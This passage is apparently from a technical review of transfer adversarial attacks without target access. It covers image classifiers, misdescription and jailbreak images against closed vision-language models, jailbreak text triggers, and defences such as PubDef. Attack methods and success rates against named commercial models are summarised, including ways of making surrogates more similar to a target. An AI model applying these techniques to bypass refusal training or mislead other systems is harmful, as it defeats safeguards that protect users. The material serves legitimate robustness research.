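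A further problem would remain even with a complete proof. The attacker needs to know a class that contains the target, and a broader class gives a weaker guarantee. If every model in F₁ is also in F₂, then

v(F₂) ≤ v(F₁),

because the target's side has more models to choose from. Bose and colleagues illustrate this with points arranged in two interlocking crescents. Against linear classifiers, the best attack moves each crescent as a whole, while against classifiers that can draw curves, it pushes the tips of the crescents together. The more flexible the class, the less damage the best attack could do.

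If F contains every possible function, the attacker can rely only on cases where images from two classes can be altered to become identical. Such overlap is unlikely between photographs of cats and lorries at ε = 0.03. In the zero-knowledge setting, the attacker therefore has to choose between a narrow F that might not contain the target and a broad F that gives almost no guarantee of success.

### What the game achieves in practice

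Bose and colleagues built the game from neural networks anyway, using a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and about 0.03 on CIFAR-10. In the first experiment, the attacker had the target's architecture but different training data, with 10,000 examples in each split. This setup falls outside the definition of zero-knowledge. In the second, the attacker had the training data but not the architecture. The table shows the share of altered images that the targets misclassified, with the best of the simpler transfer attacks for comparison.

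| Surrogate and target | Best simpler attack | Bose and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet on MNIST, different training data | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, different training data | 84.0% | 87.0% |
| ResNet-18 to VGG-16, same training data | 77.4% | 93.8% |
| ResNet-18 to DenseNet-121, same training data | 87.1% | 93.1% |
| ResNet-18 to Wide ResNet, same training data | 74.0% | 80.2% |
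| ResNet-18 to Inception v3, same training data | 85.8% | 88.4% |

The game clearly helped when the architecture changed, but less when only the training data did. DIM, which combines momentum with random resizing, was the simpler attack in every row. When the attacker had both the architecture and the full training set, DIM scored higher than the game on CIFAR-10, 99.9% to 98.5%.

Some results also depended heavily on the surrogate. With a Wide ResNet as the surrogate, the original version of the game fooled VGG-16 only 40.8% of the time, compared with about 68% for DIM. A revised version reached 86.2%. This dependence is hard to reconcile with a guarantee for a whole class of models, but one might expect it from a useful method whose proof does not apply to the networks tested.

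The game could also improve the attack because adversarially trained models often make better surrogates, which has little to do with equilibria. Bose and colleagues got the best results when they added adversarial training to the classifier's side. They had not yet applied the method to ImageNet and describe doing so as a major challenge.

Their weakest result came from an MNIST network trained with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training method. At ε = 0.3, the attack raised the network's error rate only from 0.8% to 5.9%, though none of the simpler attacks raised it above 3.1%. If one model in the class keeps a low loss after every allowed change, the value of the game stays low, however easily the attack fools the other models.

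## Transfer to closed vision-language and language models

Nearly all the targets described so far are classifiers, but many people now use more general models through online services. A large language model writes text in reply to text, and a vision-language model also accepts images. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the parameters of their leading models, so a zero-knowledge attacker has to build the attack on open models, whose parameters anyone can download.

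Researchers have attacked these services with two goals. One is misdescription, in which a slightly altered picture of one thing makes the model describe another. The other is jailbreaking, which means getting past the refusal training that teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. Images made for misdescription often transfer to commercial models, while jailbreak images have mostly failed to transfer even between open models.

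### What changes when the target is a general model

A vision-language model usually has three parts. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, write the whole system as

F(x, q) = h(p(e(x)), q),

where x is the image and q is the question. The vision encoder e turns the image into lists of numbers, the projector p converts these into a form that the language model accepts, and the language model h writes the answer. An altered image has to keep its effect through all three.

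Vision-language and language models answer in free text, so there is no wrong label to count. Researchers usually use another language model, called the judge, to classify which answers count as a success. The success rate then depends on the judge and its threshold as well as on the attack.

Text inputs also limit the attacker. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can swap one token for another but can't change a token slightly, the way a pixel value can be changed by 1/255. The attacker can therefore use the gradient only to find swaps to try, and the usual perturbation budget doesn't apply.

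A closed service may resize or compress images, add hidden instructions, or filter requests and answers without the attacker knowing. For this reason, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, say little about their results on closed models. They also note that a company may have blocked a published attack without telling anyone. A failed attack on a service may therefore be due to a filter rather than the model itself.

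An attacker who wants a harmful answer from the target will eventually read its output. The zero-knowledge setting can therefore only require that the attacker make the input without using any of the target's outputs.

### Making a model misdescribe an image

Most of these attacks use CLIP as a surrogate. CLIP is an open pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, whose training gives a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) proposed using such encoders to attack closed models such as GPT-4. In the common version, the attacker picks a guide image x_g that shows what the model should describe, then alters the original until the encoder gives the two similar embeddings:

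maximise over x' the cosine of the angle between e(x') and e(x_g), with ‖x' − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The attacker needs neither a language model nor the target's labels.

Early versions rarely worked on commercial models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, found that failed attacks spread their changes almost evenly over the picture, with no recognisable detail. In about 20% of cases the target described the picture vaguely, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Their method, M-Attack, compares random crops of the altered picture with the guide image, so that details of the guide build up where the crops overlap. It averages this comparison over three CLIP encoders.

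They tested the attack on 100 photographs at ε = 16/255. The target model described both the altered photograph and the guide image, and GPT-4o scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score above 0.3 counted as a success. As a second measure, they gave each guide image several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and had GPT-4o check how many matched the description of the altered photograph.

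| Target | Similarity above 0.3 | At least one keyword | More than half | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 53% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 16% | 3% |

The paper's headline figure of over 90% therefore applies to three OpenAI models under a lenient threshold. The target model usually described something related to the guide image but seldom described the whole image. A single matching keyword is also weak evidence, since an earlier attack that almost never passed the similarity test still matched a keyword in 4% to 9% of cases.

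Halving the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 4/255 cut the attack success rate from 82% to 26% on GPT-4o and from 5% to 1% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Models that reason at length before answering, such as o1, were about as easy to fool as the others. Li and colleagues suggest that these models reason only in text, after the same vision components have already misread the image.

The main comparison used a smaller step size for Claude 3.5 Sonnet than for the other targets. That step size may have been tuned on Claude, which would make the Claude figure slightly too high for the zero-knowledge setting.

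### Newer models and stricter thresholds

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) repeats this kind of test on newer models. Its attack, IAU-FOA, matches the embeddings of whole images and of groups of small patches. It gives less weight to groups with no good counterpart in the guide image and varies the picture's brightness and colour at each step. It uses five surrogates: three CLIP encoders, the vision model DINOv2 and a small open vision-language model.

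They used 1,000 image pairs, kept the budget at 16/255 and raised the threshold to 0.5, the level at which they consider the two descriptions to share a subject. They also ran M-Attack with the same five surrogates.

| Target | M-Attack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.9% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9% | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5% | 82.2% |
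| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | not tested | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not tested | 81.2% |

M-Attack's success rates of 95% on GPT-4o and 28.5% on GPT-5.5 were measured at different thresholds. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) used the same threshold, 0.8, for two models, and M-Attack succeeded 22.4% of the time on GPT-4o and 2.1% on GPT-5.4. The stricter threshold thus greatly lowered the success rate on GPT-4o, but GPT-5.4 was also much harder to fool. The paper's own attack succeeded 54.3% of the time on GPT-4o and 17.7% on GPT-5.4.

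Claude models show no such trend. M-Attack did better on Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026 than on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2025, even though the threshold was higher. The two extra surrogates may explain part of this. Evidently, not all newer commercial models are more resistant to an old attack, and a better attack can recover most of the success that the old one has lost.

Jia and colleagues chose three of their attack's settings by comparing success rates on closed models, so the results on those models do not quite meet the zero-knowledge definition. The final attack averaged 85.5% across six targets on the 100 image pairs used to choose the settings, and 75.0% on the full 1,000 pairs. The drop is probably due to the 100 pairs being easier rather than to overfitting, since two rival attacks also lost about ten points.

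The tests from August 2026 are better evidence because they covered five models that were not used to choose the settings, including the last three in the table. IAU-FOA averaged 66.7% on these models, compared with 45.2% for the best competing attack. An attacker can therefore often make a current commercial model misdescribe an image without any feedback from it, at least with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

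### Processing, encoders and hidden overlap

Ordinary image processing gives the target only limited protection. Jia and colleagues applied six treatments to the altered images before sending them to the commercial models, again using 100 pairs. JPEG compression reduced IAU-FOA's average success from 85.5% to 80.3%. A median filter, which replaces each value with the median of its neighbourhood, reduced it to 60.5%. The most effective treatment, a learned image cleaner called DISCO, reduced it to 58.7%.

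In a separate test on image classifiers, Wang and colleagues found that an attack made to get past one image cleaner often gets past others. At ε = 4/255, it succeeded 80.4% of the time on average against filters, compression and cleaners based on image generators. The surrogate and target used the same classifier behind the cleaner, so the test measured transfer between cleaners, not between complete systems.

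They also warn that an untargeted attack at 16/255 may succeed simply because the perturbation degrades the image. This is less of a concern for misdescription attacks, which must make the model describe particular content.

Transfer may depend on how closely the target's image encoder resembles CLIP. Many open vision-language models use a CLIP encoder, and the closed ones may use something similar. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which studies images that lead AI agents to ignore price limits, includes a preliminary test on other encoders. Attack success fell from 82% on a CLIP encoder to 52% on EVA-CLIP, a close relative, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. The paper also reports transfer rates to GPT-4o of 13% to 16% with one surrogate and 41% to 45% with several.

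Wang and colleagues tested how adversarial training of the encoder affects transfer, changing only the encoder and keeping the projector and language model fixed. Examples made on an ordinary CLIP encoder transferred poorly to adversarially trained encoders, but examples made on one adversarially trained encoder did transfer to others. This agrees with Awad and colleagues' comparison of image classifiers.

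Even so, *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports that attacks using a single CLIP surrogate had targeted success rates of 80% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 64% on GPT-4 and 54% on GPT-4o. M-Attack had done far better on GPT-4o than on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so which model is easier to fool may depend on the attack. GPT-4o also recognised 24% of the images as attacks, a kind of failure that does not occur with an ordinary classifier.

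### Images aimed at refusal training

By contrast, the evidence on jailbreak images points against transfer. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open vision-language models, looking for a single image that would make a model answer many different harmful requests. They adjusted the image to make the harmful answers in a set of request and answer pairs more probable. The image did not need to look like anything in particular, so they did not have to keep the changes small. Claude 3 Opus then judged whether the models' new answers were both harmful and useful.

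The search always succeeded on the model under attack, usually within 500 steps. The images had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model. An image found using eight surrogates at once worked on all eight but on no model outside the group, and finding it took about as many steps as finding one for a single model.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tried to make transfer easier. They took four models that started from identical parameters and trained on overlapping data, and made the image on one of them, the surrogate. On the other three, the judge's score for harmful and useful answers rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the surrogate. They also attacked one model partway through its training and tried the image on later versions of it. The effect faded as training continued, and after three passes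 through the data the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack.

Using eight near-copies of the target as surrogates finally produced an image that worked almost as well on the target as on the surrogates. But building such a collection requires knowing the target's components and much of its training, which the zero-knowledge setting rules out. One variant resisted even this attack. It started from the same parameters as the others, but its developers had first trained the projector alone, then together with the language model.

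The researchers do not claim that transferable jailbreak images are impossible, and two later papers report some success. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, agree that earlier methods transfer poorly but say theirs transfers from a single surrogate to models of other families. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports average success rates of 17.0% on GPT-4o, 29.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34.8% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, at a budget of 32/255.

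These results weaken any claim that vision-language models are immune. But they do not show that current leading models are vulnerable, because the closed targets were older models or, in Cui and colleagues' case, small ones such as GPT-4.1 nano. The rates in *Seeing No Evil* also varied with the set of harmful requests, from 11.4% to 58.7% on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Do the results conflict?

Li and colleagues' success and Schaeffer and colleagues' failure are compatible, because the two groups measured different things.

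| | Li and colleagues | Schaeffer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Description of a chosen image | Harmful and useful answers to many requests |
| Surrogates | Three image encoders | One to eight complete vision-language models |
| Targets | Closed commercial models | Open models |
| Size of change | At most 16/255 | No small budget |
| Judge | GPT-4o compares two descriptions | Claude 3 Opus rates the answer |

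It is still unclear why one goal transfers so much better than the other. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image gives the attacker too much freedom, so the search finds a solution specific to the surrogate. There are about 10¹⁰⁴ possible jailbreak texts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000, while the number of possible 512 × 512 pixel images has almost 1.9 million digits.

A large number of possible changes can't by itself explain why an attack fails to transfer. M-Attack's examples transfer, even though it can change each of an image's 150,528 values by up to 16 levels in either direction. That allows far more possible changes than a short text does, a number with more than 200,000 digits.

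Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer another account. They distinguish attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representation of that input. Suppose a network computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the representation, a list of H numbers. A second network can give exactly the same outputs with a different representation:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix.

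Any change to the input x has the same effect on both networks. But adding δ to the representation shifts the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). If Q is a random rotation, the best attack on the first network has an average effect of zero on the second. The standard deviation is 1/√H of the attack's effect on the first network, or about 1.6% for a representation of H = 4,096 numbers.

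The researchers apply this to vision-language models by treating text as the language model's true input and an image as a disturbance of its internal representation. In their experiments, jailbreak images did transfer when the models' representations after the projector were similar enough. They also made jailbreak texts using pairs of vision-language models and tested them on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher when the models shared a language model. The texts could transfer between models where images had failed, though not reliably.

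This account is incomplete because misdescription attacks also enter through the image. The two kinds of attack may transfer differently because their goals differ. When an image is altered so that the encoder represents it as a cake, the attack relies on a meaning that every projector has learned to pass on, however it represents cakes internally. A jailbreak image has to produce an unusual state inside the language model, which no projector has learned to preserve. The variant with separate projector training fits this explanation, which is an inference from several experiments. To test it directly, one could make both kinds of image on the same surrogates and try them on the same targets.

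### Jailbreak texts and the claim of universal transfer

The best-known transfer attack on language models uses only text. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used gradients from open models to find triggers, strings of tokens that make a model answer a harmful request when added to the end of it. They reported that these triggers also worked on commercial models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Bard. Gupta and colleagues put the average gain on closed models at about 24% for triggers made on Vicuna, an open model.

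Such results are hard to interpret partly because of how success is judged. Zou and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrases, but an answer can avoid those phrases and still be useless or harmless. Meade and colleagues instead used Llama Guard, a language model trained to recognise harmful content.

They followed Zou and colleagues' method with three sets of open surrogates, made three triggers on each, and tested them on 13 open models. They counted only the rise in harmful answers that the trigger caused:

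max(0, harmful answers with the trigger − harmful answers without it), in percentage points.

The tests used the same 25 requests on which the researchers had developed the triggers, which should have favoured the attack, but transfer was still inconsistent. Some triggers worked on models whose safety training consisted of imitating example answers. The average rise was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β, which were trained on comparisons between better and worse answers. Since the measure can't be negative, none of the triggers included in that average could have caused any rise.

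Using models of the second type as surrogates did not solve the problem. Triggers made on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion version, and vice versa. Often the search had barely worked on the surrogate itself, so there was little to transfer. For example, triggers made on Llama2-13B-Chat raised that model's own rate of harmful answers by an average of only four percentage points.

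Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Their findings show that success on a few targets did not justify a claim about language models in general, though not that Zou and colleagues' measurements were wrong. The findings also leave open whether some other trigger would work, so Meade and colleagues ask for results over a stated number of attempts and a wide range of models.

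### Similar models and stronger jailbreaks

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested two possible predictors of when attacks transfer, using 20 open language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They combined 33 known jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers from each model to each of the 10,329 resulting inputs. The StrongREJECT judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 based on how harmful and helpful it was.

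The first predictor is a jailbreak's strength on the surrogate, defined as the average of its ten scores. A jailbreak counts as successful on the target if the highest of its ten scores there passes 0.5. This is a generous standard. If each answer has a 10% chance of passing the threshold, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A study that collects one answer per input would report 10% for the same jailbreak.

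The second predictor is the similarity of the two models' representations. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, the researchers listed the 100 other prompts that each model represents most similarly. They then divided the number of neighbours on both models' lists by the number on at least one. If two models shared 50 of every 100 neighbours, the score would be 50/150, or about 0.33. Because the prompts are harmless, the score does not depend directly on how the models refuse requests.

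Stronger jailbreaks were more likely to transfer, and a jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models were similar. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer by this measure, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. The relationship was closer among models with at least 14 billion parameters. These results usefully extend the work on image classifiers, but all the models were open and came from three families. As with CKA, an attacker can't compute the similarity score for a closed model.

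Angell and colleagues then deliberately made a surrogate more similar to its target. They collected the target's answers to 52,000 harmless requests and trained the surrogate to imitate them, adding some of the surrogate's own refusals so that it would keep its safety training. In three pairs of models from different families, this made the two models' representations more similar, and jailbreaks made on the surrogate transferred better to the target.

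The experiment is better evidence of causation than the correlation is, because the researchers changed the similarity themselves. It also shows that a target's harmless answers can help an attacker. But collecting those answers requires query access, as did Papernot and colleagues' surrogate.

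## Whether keeping a model secret protects it

Companies that sell access to their leading models usually keep the parameters on their own servers. The idea that this makes a model safe from adversarial examples rests on two premises:

1. An attacker who doesn't have the target's parameters can't compute its gradient.
2. An effective attack needs that gradient.

In the zero-knowledge setting, an attacker cannot compute the target's gradient, although an attacker with query access can estimate it from the target's scores. The attack can succeed without that gradient because the attacker needs a change that raises the target's loss, and the gradient of another model trained for the same task often leads to one.

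In one case, an attack computed on another model worked better than one computed on the target itself. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) tested an adversarially trained Inception v3 that misclassified 22.0% of unaltered ImageNet photographs. They then altered the photographs with a single gradient-sign step at ε = 16/256 (about 0.06). The error rate rose to 26.6% when they computed the step on the network itself, and to 36.3% when they computed it on Inception v4, a standard network.

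The parameters were still useful to an attacker with a better method. When the researchers moved the image in a random direction before computing the gradient, the same network's error rate rose to 64.8%.

### What secrecy still achieves

Transfer attacks usually succeed less often than attacks on a model the attacker holds, by an amount that depends on the attacker's goal and budget. In their July 2026 study of defences, Wang and colleagues made adversarial examples on a standard ResNet-50 and tested them on three other undefended ImageNet networks, using only images that all the networks had classified correctly. The table shows the results for OPS, the most transferable attack in the comparison.

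| Goal | Budget | Success on the surrogate | Average success on the other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 16/255 | 99.8% | 71.9% |
| Any wrong label | 4/255 | 96.4% | 14.3% |
| A chosen label | 16/255 | 100% | 11.7% |
| A chosen label | 4/255 | 95.0% | 0.3% |

The surrogate column roughly shows how well the attacker could do with the target's parameters. By that measure, secrecy lowers an untargeted attacker's success rate by about 28 percentage points at the larger budget and 82 at the smaller one. It stops nearly all targeted attacks at 4/255.

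Secrecy also leaves the attacker unsure which surrogate to use. At 16/255, untargeted OPS examples made on the ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B 65.0% of the time and Swin-B 67.2%, while those made on a ConvNeXt-B fooled them 92.8% and 96.6% of the time. An attacker who can't test examples on the target can't tell which surrogate works better, and the target's owner can't predict which one the attacker will use.

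Another way to measure the benefit is by how much more the attacker has to change the image. Carlini and Wagner found that examples on CIFAR-10 needed about four times as much distortion to transfer, but people still could not see the changes.

### Training on attacks from other models

A secret model is still vulnerable to transferred adversarial examples, so researchers have developed defences against them. Tramèr and colleagues developed an early one, ensemble adversarial training, in their work on misleading gradients.

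Adversarial training on ImageNet then relied on one-step attacks, which are cheap to compute. A network can achieve a low loss on such examples in two ways. It can learn to resist every change within the budget, or its loss can become so sharply curved near the training images that a single step goes in a poor direction. In the second case, called gradient masking,

L(θ, x₁, y) ≪ max over x' of L(θ, x', y),

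where x₁ is the one-step example and x' is any image within the budget. The network looks robust because the attack has become weak. In the adversarially trained Inception v3, the average cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step changes was only 0.02, compared with 0.13 in the standard version.

Ensemble adversarial training trains a network partly on adversarial examples made on other networks, whose parameters stay fixed, so the network being trained can't weaken these examples by changing its own gradient. Tramèr and colleagues tested the method with 20 attacks transferred from networks they had not used in training. The table gives the results for Inception ResNet v2 at ε = 16/256.

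| Training | Error rate without an attack | Highest error rate under a transferred attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.6% | 44.4% |
| Adversarial, one-step | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| Ensemble adversarial | 20.2% | 27.0% |

They also proved a bound on errors under future transfer attacks, provided these are not "much stronger" on average than the attacks used in training. That condition matters because attackers have since improved. None of the 20 attacks used momentum or random transformations of the input, so the 27.0% applies to the threat in 2017.

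The model came first among 70 submissions in the opening round of a 2017 competition on defences, with an average accuracy of 95.3% on the attacked images. Its developers then published it, which let other competitors attack it directly. The eventual winner, another team's defence, also averaged 95.3%, even though its accuracy fell to 11.8% on some attacks. The best defence by worst-case accuracy, which added random changes to the input before passing it to the published model, never fell below 53.6%.

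### A defence that depends on secrecy

In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) treat secrecy as one part of a larger defence. They assume the owner hides the parameters and uses other measures against attackers who send many queries. They train the model to resist attackers who download public models for the same task and use them as surrogates.

They describe the problem as a game in which the attacker picks a public model and an attack method. In a small example with four public models and PGD, the owner could train four networks, one against each surrogate, and choose between them at random. With the best strategy on both sides, the average accuracy was 73.0%. A single network trained against all four surrogates did much better, with an accuracy of at least 90.4% against each. Its training minimises the average of

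L(f(x), y) + Σᵢ πᵢ · L(f(xᵢ'), y),

where xᵢ' is the example made with the attacker's i-th option and πᵢ is the weight given to that option. Since the surrogates don't change, the owner can make all the examples in advance.

There are too many public models to train against all of them, so Sitawarin and colleagues used one from each of up to four groups. The groups are standard models, models trained to resist ordinary image corruption, and two groups of adversarially trained models, each based on a different measure of the size of a change. They tested the resulting model with 11 attack methods on each of 24 public models, or 264 combinations. The table shows accuracy without an attack and under the most successful combination.

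| Model | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, worst attack | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef was more accurate than the adversarially trained models both with and without an attack. It also remained fairly accurate against combinations it had not trained on. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 70.6% against the combinations used in training and 63.0% against the most effective of the others.

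This protection disappears if the parameters leak, because an attacker who has them can reduce PubDef's accuracy to 0% with ordinary PGD. Queries are almost as damaging. With 1,000 queries, *Square Attack* reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.8%. Adding random noise to the inputs raised accuracy under attack to 79.8%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 88.9%.

PubDef also assumes that the attacker can't train a surrogate. The zero-knowledge definition allows an attacker any amount of data and computing power, so these results cover only part of the setting. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could probably collect a training set, pay people to label it and get around the defence with a private surrogate.

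### Attacks on strongly defended models

Most research on transfer attacks uses undefended targets, which can make the attacks look more powerful than they are. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 attacks on adversarially trained ImageNet models, using 5,000 images and a budget of 4/255. Nine need no queries. One of these, LGV, collects many slightly different versions of a surrogate and uses them together. With a standard surrogate, it succeeded 90.11% of the time against an undefended ResNet-50.

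The table compares LGV's results against defended models with those of *Square Attack*, which queries the target, and AutoAttack, which has access to the target's parameters. All the attacks were untargeted.

| Defended target | Full access (AutoAttack) | Queries (*Square Attack*) | No queries (LGV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 2.27% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 2.92% |
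| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 2.58% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.03% |

Secrecy is therefore much more useful when the model is also robust. On the defended ResNet-50, an attacker with the parameters succeeded about 15 times as often as one using LGV. The three ResNets had only standard adversarial training, a method from 2017, so even a fairly simple defence stopped nearly all the transferred examples.

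The result depends on the surrogate, however. Against Swin-L, an attack called GHOST succeeded 0.53% of the time with a standard surrogate and 8.16% with an adversarially trained one. Djilani and colleagues found that robust surrogates raised the success rate against defended targets by about six percentage points on average, but lowered it by 35 points against an undefended ResNet-50. These averages include some attacks that send queries.

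Awad and colleagues instead found that robust surrogates were better, on average, against both kinds of target. Their budget was four times as large, which may explain the difference. The standard surrogate in *RobustBlack*, a WideResNet, was also closely related to the undefended target, and Awad and colleagues found exceptions in such cases. At small budgets, an owner may therefore gain something by hiding how the model was trained, because the attacker could choose the wrong kind of surrogate.

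The low success rates in *RobustBlack* seem to conflict with Sitawarin and colleagues' results. In their tests, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from the same source fell from 63.0% accuracy to 36.2% under the worst transferred attack. Their public surrogates may have included that network or a near copy, which would explain the drop. The 36.2% is close to the 34.96% accuracy that Djilani and colleagues list for the ResNet-50 when the attacker has its parameters. If the surrogates did include such a network, PubDef's advantage over an adversarially trained model that really is secret is smaller than its 27-point lead on ImageNet.

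One of the nine defended models combined a robust network with a standard one. It was the second most robust of the nine when the attacker had full access, but several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled the models with only standard adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suggest that examples made on standard surrogates exploited its standard network.

### Weaknesses that defended models share

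If most defended models have similar weaknesses, an attacker can use a public model to attack a private one. Wang and colleagues argue that defended models share weaknesses because their defences have similar aims. Adversarial training and image cleaning both make models ignore small changes that don't affect what a picture shows, and the few changes that still fool them may be the same for many models.

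To test this, they marked each value in an image according to whether raising it would increase, reduce or barely change the model's loss. The resulting maps had little in common across standard classifiers, but those for adversarially trained classifiers overlapped, even across architectures, and their sensitive areas were mostly on the object in the picture.

Examples also transferred better between adversarially trained models. At ε = 4/255, PGD examples made on a standard ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 0.4% of the time. Examples made on adversarially trained networks with other architectures fooled it about 7% of the time, while an attacker who had its parameters fooled it 32.2% of the time.

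The average across all pairs of adversarially trained classifiers was only 5.8%. The study's subtitle, *One Breach Exposes the Family*, is therefore too strong for these models at small budgets. At 16/255, the average was 37.2% with PGD and 48.5% with OPS.

The evidence on image cleaners is stronger. DiffPure, for example, adds noise to an image, then removes the noise with an image generator. An ordinary attack on the classifier behind it succeeded only 6.0% of the time at 4/255. Computing the attack through a simpler cleaner of the same general kind raised the success rate to 63.6%. Targeted examples also transferred, succeeding 81% of the time on average across eight cleaners at 16/255.

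The surrogate and target share a classifier in these tests. Wang and colleagues argue that this doesn't guarantee transfer, since examples computed through a simple averaging filter fooled the DiffPure system only 7.4% of the time. This is a fair point, but attacks could still succeed much less often if the attacker also had to guess the classifier.

The finding is a problem for defences that choose a cleaner at random for each image, because random choice helps only if an example that gets past one cleaner usually fails against the others. An owner might do better with different kinds of defence, such as a cleaner in front of an adversarially trained classifier, but Wang and colleagues did not test transfer between the two kinds.

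### Why query monitoring doesn't help

Query limits, hidden scores and stateful detectors do nothing against a zero-knowledge attacker who sends a single finished image. An attacker who sends many versions of the same image, hoping that one works, could still trigger a detector that looks for near-duplicates. The attacker can avoid this by altering a different image each time, if any image would serve the purpose.

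### Exposure to surrogates nobody has tested

An owner can test a model against attacks built on known surrogates, but an attacker may use a different one. The deepfake-detector study found that targets that resisted attacks from most surrogates were often easy to fool with the best one. Sun and colleagues' attack on the first layers of a poorly trained network was much more effective against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than an attack with the full training data.

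Cox and Bunzel argue that testing every possible surrogate is infeasible. The regions in which two models make the same errors can extend in many directions, and no practical method maps all of them. They also cite a proof that a related problem, training a simple classifier on data with outliers, is computationally hard. The proof is weak support because it concerns a different problem, and because an owner could still estimate the risk from a sample of surrogates even if an exact answer were infeasible to compute.

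In November 2025 they proposed choosing that sample by CKA score, so that it includes some surrogates whose internal representations are similar to the model's and some whose representations are not. The owner should use at least three surrogates, preferably five or more, with at least one from each group.

The plan is more sensible than testing only with similar models, but it doesn't yet give an owner an estimate of risk. Cox and Bunzel say the estimate would come from regression, without specifying what the regression would predict or from which measurements. Without experiments, it is also unclear whether the chosen surrogates would reveal more weaknesses than randomly selected ones.

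Testing only five surrogates gives the owner weak assurance. Even if the owner could draw them at random from all those an attacker might use, finding no successful attack would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 45% of surrogates produce attacks that fool the target (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). To show with the same confidence that fewer than 5% do, the owner would have to test 59 surrogates and find no successful attack. In practice the assurance is weaker, because attackers don't choose surrogates at random.

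The defence experiments suggest that the owner should also vary how the surrogates were trained. When Sitawarin and colleagues left one of the two most important groups out of PubDef's training, its accuracy under the worst attack fell by 28.5% or 31.7%, depending on the group. Adding more models from groups already included raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. Djilani and colleagues similarly found that the gradients of robust targets were more like those of robust surrogates, even when the architectures were very different. A test with five standard networks of widely varied architectures could therefore miss most of the risk.

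### What passing a test means

An attacker with full access can always ignore the parameters and use a transfer attack, so a model that fails a zero-knowledge test will also fail against a better-informed attacker. Passing the test, however, is only weak evidence that the model would withstand such an attacker. PubDef's accuracy on ImageNet was 63.0% under the worst of 264 transferred attacks, and zero once the attacker had its parameters.

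Carlini and Wagner found the same pattern with detectors, in tests where the "zero-knowledge" attacker had the classifier but didn't know about the detector. One defence, which gave a digit classifier an extra label for adversarial inputs, caught 98.5% of the zero-knowledge attacker's examples. An attacker who knew the defence and its parameters succeeded every time, and needed changes only about 10% larger than those that fooled the unprotected classifier.

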